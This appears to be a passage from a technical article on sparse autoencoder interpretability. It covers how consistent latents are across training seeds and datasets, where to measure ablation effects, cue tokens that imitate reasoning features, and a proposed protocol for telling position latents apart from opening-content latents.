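The dataset mattered more than the seed. The lowest match, 6%, was between SAEs trained on synthetic stories and those trained on general web text, and the highest was between SAEs trained on two broad collections. The forum study's author reported, in a reply to a comment, that SAEs trained on one dataset still explained most of the variance on the others. Two SAEs can therefore preserve much the same information while dividing it among different latents. In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature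 Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that this inconsistency undermines the reliability of SAE research.

Nobody seems to have measured whether position latents are more stable than others, and neither study reports a separate rate for them. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents which fired most often tended to have matches in all the other SAEs, so broad position latents may be more stable. But they found less agreement in early layers, where many of the known position latents are. A smooth position curve also gives an SAE many equally good ways to place its bands, so different SAEs may place them differently.

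A cosine threshold could hide such differences. Suppose 512 positions lie evenly around a circle. Two atoms in the plane of that circle have a cosine above 0.7 if their peaks are up to 64 positions apart, so a latent for index 40 would match one for index 100. A better comparison would use the latents' activations at each index and the subspaces that each SAE's position atoms span.

### Where to measure an ablation

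Researchers ablate a latent by subtracting its activation times its atom from the residual stream at one token, then measure how much the next-token probabilities change. They usually choose the token where the latent fires most strongly, and Noël showed that this choice can distort comparisons between SAEs.

Noël trained six SAEs on each of two Gemma models. The six started from the same weights and differed in one training choice each, so that a given latent could be compared across all of them. For Gemma 2 2B, two SAEs had their strongest activation of the same latent at the same token only 13.9% of the time. That is four times the chance rate, but it means that most comparisons used different tokens. The table shows how much of the variance in measured effects looked like disagreement between SAEs about particular latents:

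| Model | Each SAE at its own tokens | All SAEs at common tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the choice of token. The size of the improvement is less certain for Gemma 3, where a different rule for choosing the common tokens gave 6.3% instead of 2.4%. The comparison also covers only latents active in all six SAEs at a common token, which were 55% of those evaluated in Gemma 2 and 35% in Gemma 3. The six SAEs had little training, but the strongest token also varied among Google's released SAEs for Gemma 2, any two of which shared it for only 30 to 48% of their matched latents.

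The choice of token alone explained 67.4% of the variance in effects. A token's relative place in the text, the strength of the latent's activation and its rank together explained only 0.5% of that variation, so the result does not show that the latents track position. For a position latent, however, choosing the token also sets the index. If two SAEs have slightly shifted bands, measuring each at its own peak confuses differences between the SAEs with differences between places in the text.

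The effect of an intervention should also be divided by the size of the change it makes to the activation. In one of Noël's comparisons, this reversed which group of latents appeared more important. At GPT-2's input, the position latents for the first few tokens fire more strongly than the others, so without this correction they could look more important than they are.

A small effect from deleting a latent does not prove that the latent is irrelevant, because the rest of the model can compensate. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that this compensation differs greatly between families of SAEs. When a single-token latent from a Llama Scope SAE was deleted, the token returned to within twice its previous rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98% of the time. Latents from Gemma Scope were harder to replace.

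### Cues that imitate a feature

A latent may also respond to something that merely accompanies the supposed feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent, such as "wait", into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

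They then took 248 of the remaining latents and had a language model search for counterexamples, meaning ordinary texts that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None passed as a genuine reasoning feature, partly because the standard was strict. The search could run for ten rounds, and few latents of any kind may be free of exceptions. The 45 to 90% figure also includes small effects and counts the most effective of several ways to insert the tokens.

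Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours cues. Suppose that reasoning activates a cue direction with strength 1 and a varied pattern of total length 1 spread over 100 other directions, each with a typical strength of 0.1. An L1 penalty that reduces every strength by 0.3, and sets any below 0.3 to zero, leaves the cue at 0.7 but removes over 99.9% of the pattern's squared length.

Position fits this description of a cue because it occupies few dimensions and recurs in every text. Openings differ in wording but all occur at low position indices, so a latent that seems to represent introductions may mostly track position. A latent that seems to track early positions may instead respond to greetings and bylines.

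The same kind of test can distinguish the two, by replacing words in the middle of a text with words typical of openings and by starting other inputs in the middle of an article. Replacing words is better here than inserting them, as Ma and colleagues did in one of their methods, because an insertion also changes the index of every later token.

### A protocol for one latent

Suppose that a latent is active on average at tokens 10 to 30 and almost nowhere else. There are at least four explanations for this pattern if it comes from the model: the latent could track absolute position, distance from the start of a document, content typical of openings, or a conjunction of that content with an early index. It could also be an accident of one SAE's training. The following tests, on texts that played no part in selecting the latent, would help to decide between these explanations:

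1. **Same text, shifted.** Put 100 tokens from the middle of another article before a document, with a normal document break between them. This works for rotary models too.
2. **Different texts, same position.** Start many inputs in the middle of articles and code files, and look at tokens 10 to 30. The exhaustive test in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* is possible only at the input, so in deeper layers one has to sample.
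3. **Shuffled words.** Shuffle all the words of a document, keeping any marker at the start in place. Unlike shuffling the position embeddings, this leaves the model's position signal intact.
4. **Unseen lengths.** Run the model on texts several times longer than those used to train the SAE.
5. **A second seed.** Train another SAE with a different seed, and preferably a third on other data. Compare activations by index as well as atoms.
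6. **An intervention.** Remove the latent's contribution at a fixed set of tokens between 10 and 30. As a control, remove a random latent's contribution, scaled to the same size.

The explanations predict different results:

| Test | Absolute position | Distance from document start | Opening content | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted text | Fires on tokens 10–30 of the added passage | Fires 10–30 tokens after the break | Follows the opening words | Stops firing |
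| Different texts | Fires about equally on all | Mostly silent | Fires only on opening words | Fires only on opening words |
| Shuffled words | Still fires at tokens 10–30 | Still fires at tokens 10–30 | Follows the words, or stops if it needs whole phrases | Fires only on opening words that land at tokens 10–30 |
| Longer texts | Silent after token 30 | Silent until another document starts | Fires wherever the words recur | Silent after token 30 |
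| Intervention | Changes position-dependent behaviour only | Changes behaviour that depends on document boundaries | Changes word predictions | Changes predictions only where the words occur early |

The results for document distance rest on the assumption that the model distinguishes a real opening from the middle of an article. If it treats every input as a new document, the latent would also fire at the start of the added passage and on the texts in the second test.

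Training the SAE with a second seed tests whether the pattern comes from the model or is an accident of training. If it comes from the model, the new SAE should have latents that together cover the same positions or content, even if their boundaries differ. If no such latents appear, the original may be an accident, but match rates between seeds are low, so one failure is weak evidence. A latent that fires again at regular intervals in longer texts may still track position within the training length, but its label should state that limit. If the intervention has no more effect than the control, the model may not use the signal that the latent describes, or other parts of the model may be able to replace it.

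Real latents may fall between these cases. If replacing the opening words halves the activation at token 20, for example, the latent depends on both position and content, and its label should mention both.
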